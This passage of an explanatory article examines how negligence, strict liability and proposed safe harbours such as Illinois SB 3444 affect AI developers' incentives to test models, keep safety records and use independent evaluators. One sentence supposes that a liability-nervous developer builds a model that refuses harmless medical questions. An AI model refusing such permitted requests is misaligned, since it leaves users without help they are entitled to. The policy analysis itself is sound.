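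Test records can also protect a developer. In every response Ramakrishnan found to a lawsuit over a model's dangerous behaviour, the AI developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. None argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour. In its reply to Adam Raine's parents, for instance, OpenAI wrote that it had tested GPT-4o for effects on users' mental health and that the model "passed that testing". This defence gives developers a reason to run tests, but mainly tests they expect their models to pass.

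Ramakrishnan doesn't think AI companies act only out of self-interest, and the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic support this view. But he sees no reason to assume these companies are much more public-spirited than other manufacturers of dangerous products.

### Evidence of fault and evidence of cause

Strict liability would remove part of this incentive. Skipping the study would then cost the developer $20 million on average, so it would run the study. The developer would still have some reason to avoid creating damaging records, because juries would consider what it knew when they set punitive damages or compensation for pain and suffering.

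Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. If they could do so only a quarter of the time, the developer's expected payment would fall to $5 million, and the developer would again save money by not looking.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes evidence about causes more costly to a developer than negligence does. For example, a company's search of its old conversation logs might reveal 50 injuries, with damages of $2 million each, that the victims could not otherwise trace to its model. Under strict liability, the company would owe $100 million. Under negligence, if there were a 30% chance that a court would find it careless, it would expect to owe $30 million. The company has a reason not to search under either rule, but a stronger one under strict liability.

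The same incentive can affect how a developer releases a model. If criminals use a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer's logs may record what happened. If they download a copy, victims may never learn which model the criminals used, so a developer that wants to avoid being traced gains from this riskier kind of release. Negligence law, unlike strict liability, gives the developer a reason to avoid such a release, because a court might treat it as careless.

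### When the standard is uncertain

A developer may not know how much care a court will require. Craswell and Calfee (1986) showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* that this uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little.

Suppose that ten weeks of testing is the right amount for a model that could cause $100 million of harm. Four more weeks would cost $1 million and lower the chance of harm from 10% to 9.5%, preventing $500,000 of expected harm. But if the model does cause harm, there is a 15% chance that a court will wrongly blame a developer that tested for ten weeks, and no chance that it will blame one that tested for 14. A developer that stops at ten weeks therefore expects to pay 10% × 15% × $100 million, or $1.5 million. It will spend the extra $1 million to avoid that payment, even though the public gains only half as much as the testing costs.

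Suppose courts never blame a careful developer, but a careless one escapes liability 85% of the time because most victims don't sue or can't prove their case. Cutting testing from ten weeks to four saves the developer $3 million but raises the chance of harm from 10% to 16%, which adds $6 million of expected harm. The developer expects to pay only 16% × 15% × $100 million, or $2.4 million, so it cuts the testing.

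Both kinds of error are plausible for AI, since both occurred in the American malpractice claims. The extra care that a nervous developer takes may not make anyone safer, because the developer is trying to lower its chance of blame. It may do that by producing more paperwork or by building a model that refuses harmless medical questions.

In *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov find it unsurprising that large companies lobby for clearer rules, even when those rules are less favourable to them. A company gains nothing from exceeding a vague standard by a wide margin, but it can lose a lot by falling short.

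### What lawsuits bring to light

The search for fault also produces information that outsiders would not otherwise have. In the 1990s, doctors' organisations in several countries lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability for medical injuries, although this would have made it easier for patients to win. Jacob and Shapira, in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), explain the lobbying by pointing out that insurance pays a doctor's damages but can't restore her reputation.

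In a negligence case, lawyers investigate what the defendant knew and when, whether she could have prevented the harm, and how her work compares with that of her peers. Under strict liability, they mainly have to show that her activity caused the harm. Outsiders might have to see a driver have ten accidents before they could tell from the number alone that he was a bad driver, while a single negligence case could reveal that he was watching films on his phone.

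Even a case that settles can inform the public. The Chicago Tribune's investigation of unsafe cribs and car seats, which won a Pulitzer Prize in 2008, drew on testimony and documents from parents' lawsuits that had settled without a finding of negligence.

Such details help customers judge whether a failure is likely to recur. Jacob and Shapira contrast a surgeon whose hands have become shaky with one whose eyesight was poor but who now wears glasses. Similarly, an AI developer is less likely to repeat a failure caused by a missing test that it has since added than one caused by a habit of overruling its safety staff.

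Strict liability could also push careful providers away from the people most at risk. If outsiders judge surgeons only by their accidents, a good surgeon has a reason to avoid the frailest patients, and those patients end up with surgeons who have little reputation to lose. A careful AI developer might turn away teenagers or people in crisis for the same reason.

Jacob and Shapira acknowledge that courts make mistakes, that the public ignores many lawsuits, and that litigation adds little where official investigators already publish detailed reports, as after air crashes. AI has no equivalent investigations, so lawsuits add more there. But customers learn little if the parties settle in secret or a judge seals the documents, and Jacob and Shapira want judges to weigh that loss.

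Lawsuits can reveal only records that exist, and the more a record could damage a company's reputation, the more the company gains by not creating it. A developer needs conversation logs and test results to run and improve its models, but it can more easily do without written estimates of the chance of a disaster. Lawsuits will therefore probably keep revealing what models did, while evidence of what staff feared becomes scarcer. That would be a serious loss, because written risk estimates are often the best evidence of whether a precaution was worth taking.

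### Extra damages for not investigating

Ramakrishnan describes several ways legislatures could counter these incentives. One is to require a developer that loses a lawsuit to pay extra if it had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so.

For the $1 million study to be worthwhile, the extra payment would have to exceed $100 million, since 10% × 20% × $300 million is $6 million. But the developer pays only if it loses, and hiding evidence makes losing less likely. If hiding evidence cuts the chance of losing from 20% to 10%, the extra payment would have to exceed $400 million.

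A common rule for setting such penalties divides the harm by the chance of punishment. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) shows that this often gives the wrong amount. In the second testing example, careless developers escape punishment 85% of the time, so the rule sets damages at $667 million, though anything above $125 million would stop the developer from cutting its tests. If courts also wrongly blamed careful developers 15% of the time, each would expect to pay $10 million and would test far too much.

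A careless developer could still investigate in a way that finds little. It could test single messages when the danger arises in long conversations, or bury a serious incident in a report on hundreds of trivial ones. The penalty works best for incidents that outsiders can discover on their own, because they can then check whether the developer reported them.

### Extra damages for working without outside evaluators

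A legislature could also impose extra damages on a developer that did not regularly hire competent, credibly independent outsiders to look for the kind of danger that caused the harm. This is more promising, because a developer that hires such outsiders no longer has sole control over what anyone looks for or writes down.

Ramakrishnan suggests that after a catastrophe, the company's directors and officers could also be personally liable for not using such evaluators. They would remain liable even if the company went bankrupt. Without that threat, a company facing ruin may take larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, because it has little left to lose.

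A developer could try to look careful by hiring a lenient evaluator, or by hiring a good one and restricting what it may examine. METR's review of the Hugging Face attack was competent, but its terms did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Before a court counts the hiring of an evaluator as evidence of care, it should look at what the evaluator had access to and what the developer did with the findings.

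Ramakrishnan also mentions penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after failing to take a specific precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. This would let one cautious company raise the standard for all of them, but it could also force everyone to copy an expensive precaution that does little good. A careless developer could adopt the precaution in name only, for example by running a monitor whose alerts nobody reads.

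### Inferences from missing records

Courts could hold missing records against a developer more often. The American rule on lost electronic records covers records that a company had and should have kept, so it doesn't apply to a test that nobody ran or a warning that nobody wrote down. A broader rule would let a court infer carelessness whenever a developer lacks a record that careful developers normally have.

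If 90% of careful developers and 50% of careless ones have a complete file of safety tests, a missing file has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the probability of carelessness from 20% to 56%. Once courts treat a missing file as evidence of carelessness, however, nearly every developer will make sure it has one. If 99% of careful developers and 95% of careless ones then have a file, a missing file is as strong a sign as before, but only one careless developer in 20 lacks a file, down from one in two.

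A careless developer might fill its test records with hundreds of easy tests, written up by one of its own models in an afternoon. Courts could make this harder by also expecting developers to keep each released model, so that experts could rerun the tests and try more demanding ones. But courts can't expect a record of a test nobody has thought of, so expecting test records would do little to encourage research into unfamiliar dangers.

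### Legal shields for published safety reports

A legislature could instead reward openness by giving developers that publish safety reports protection from lawsuits. The best argument for this protection is that courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity, and that society may benefit from finding out in advance how risky companies are and setting safety standards accordingly. In their view, complying with those standards should remove a company's liability entirely in some situations and only reduce the penalty in others.

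Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, offered developers protection from liability for disasters in which a model caused or materially enabled the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The disaster also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

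A developer would not be liable if it:

- had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly
- had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model
- had published a report summarising its test results and how it had dealt with the risks.

The bill would therefore have excused negligence. It also let developers write their own protocols. A protocol had to cover testing, danger thresholds, safeguards and several other subjects, but a "high-level summary" was enough, and the developer could redact trade secrets. The developer had to explain whether it would use outside evaluators but did not have to use any. It also did not have to publish the documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially in capabilities or risk from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

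Suppose each of the four invented developers' models had caused such a disaster. Developer B, which promised almost nothing, could have kept the shield by describing its one short test in general terms, unless victims could show that ignoring its staff's warnings was reckless. Developer C would have lost the shield over 300 missing hours of testing, despite its careful work. The bill therefore rewarded developers for promising little. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument gives the bill little support, because they have in mind standards based on information about how risky companies are, and SB 3444 set no minimum level of safety.

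The bill offered two other routes for a developer that already had a similar protocol. The developer could agree to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements for general-purpose models, or give a US federal agency access to its models for testing. Federal access would give outsiders some independent evidence, but the bill did not make the shield depend on what the agency found.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield. She said it had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards and had said nothing about liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's record of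 the bill, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline several times and then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 without a vote.

Both companies endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315, which became law in July and will require the independent audits. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so victims can't sue under it. But a developer faces civil penalties if it skips a required audit, fails to report a critical incident or makes prohibited false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. These penalties don't depend on a victim proving that the developer caused her injury.

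A narrower legal protection could cover a safety report rather than the company that wrote it. Courts would keep the report out of lawsuits for damages, much as they keep out the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions, but victims could still use other evidence to prove negligence. Developers would then risk less by writing down their concerns. A careless developer might put its most damaging material in the protected report and claim that the rest of its files contain nothing relevant, so the protection should not extend to the underlying test results and messages.

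Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully overcome developers' incentive not to investigate. He wants a law that requires developers to look for dangers and gives independent experts or officials the power to check their work before anyone gets hurt. Developers could no longer save money by not looking. They could still do the required tests badly, though, and the inspectors would need enough expertise to notice.
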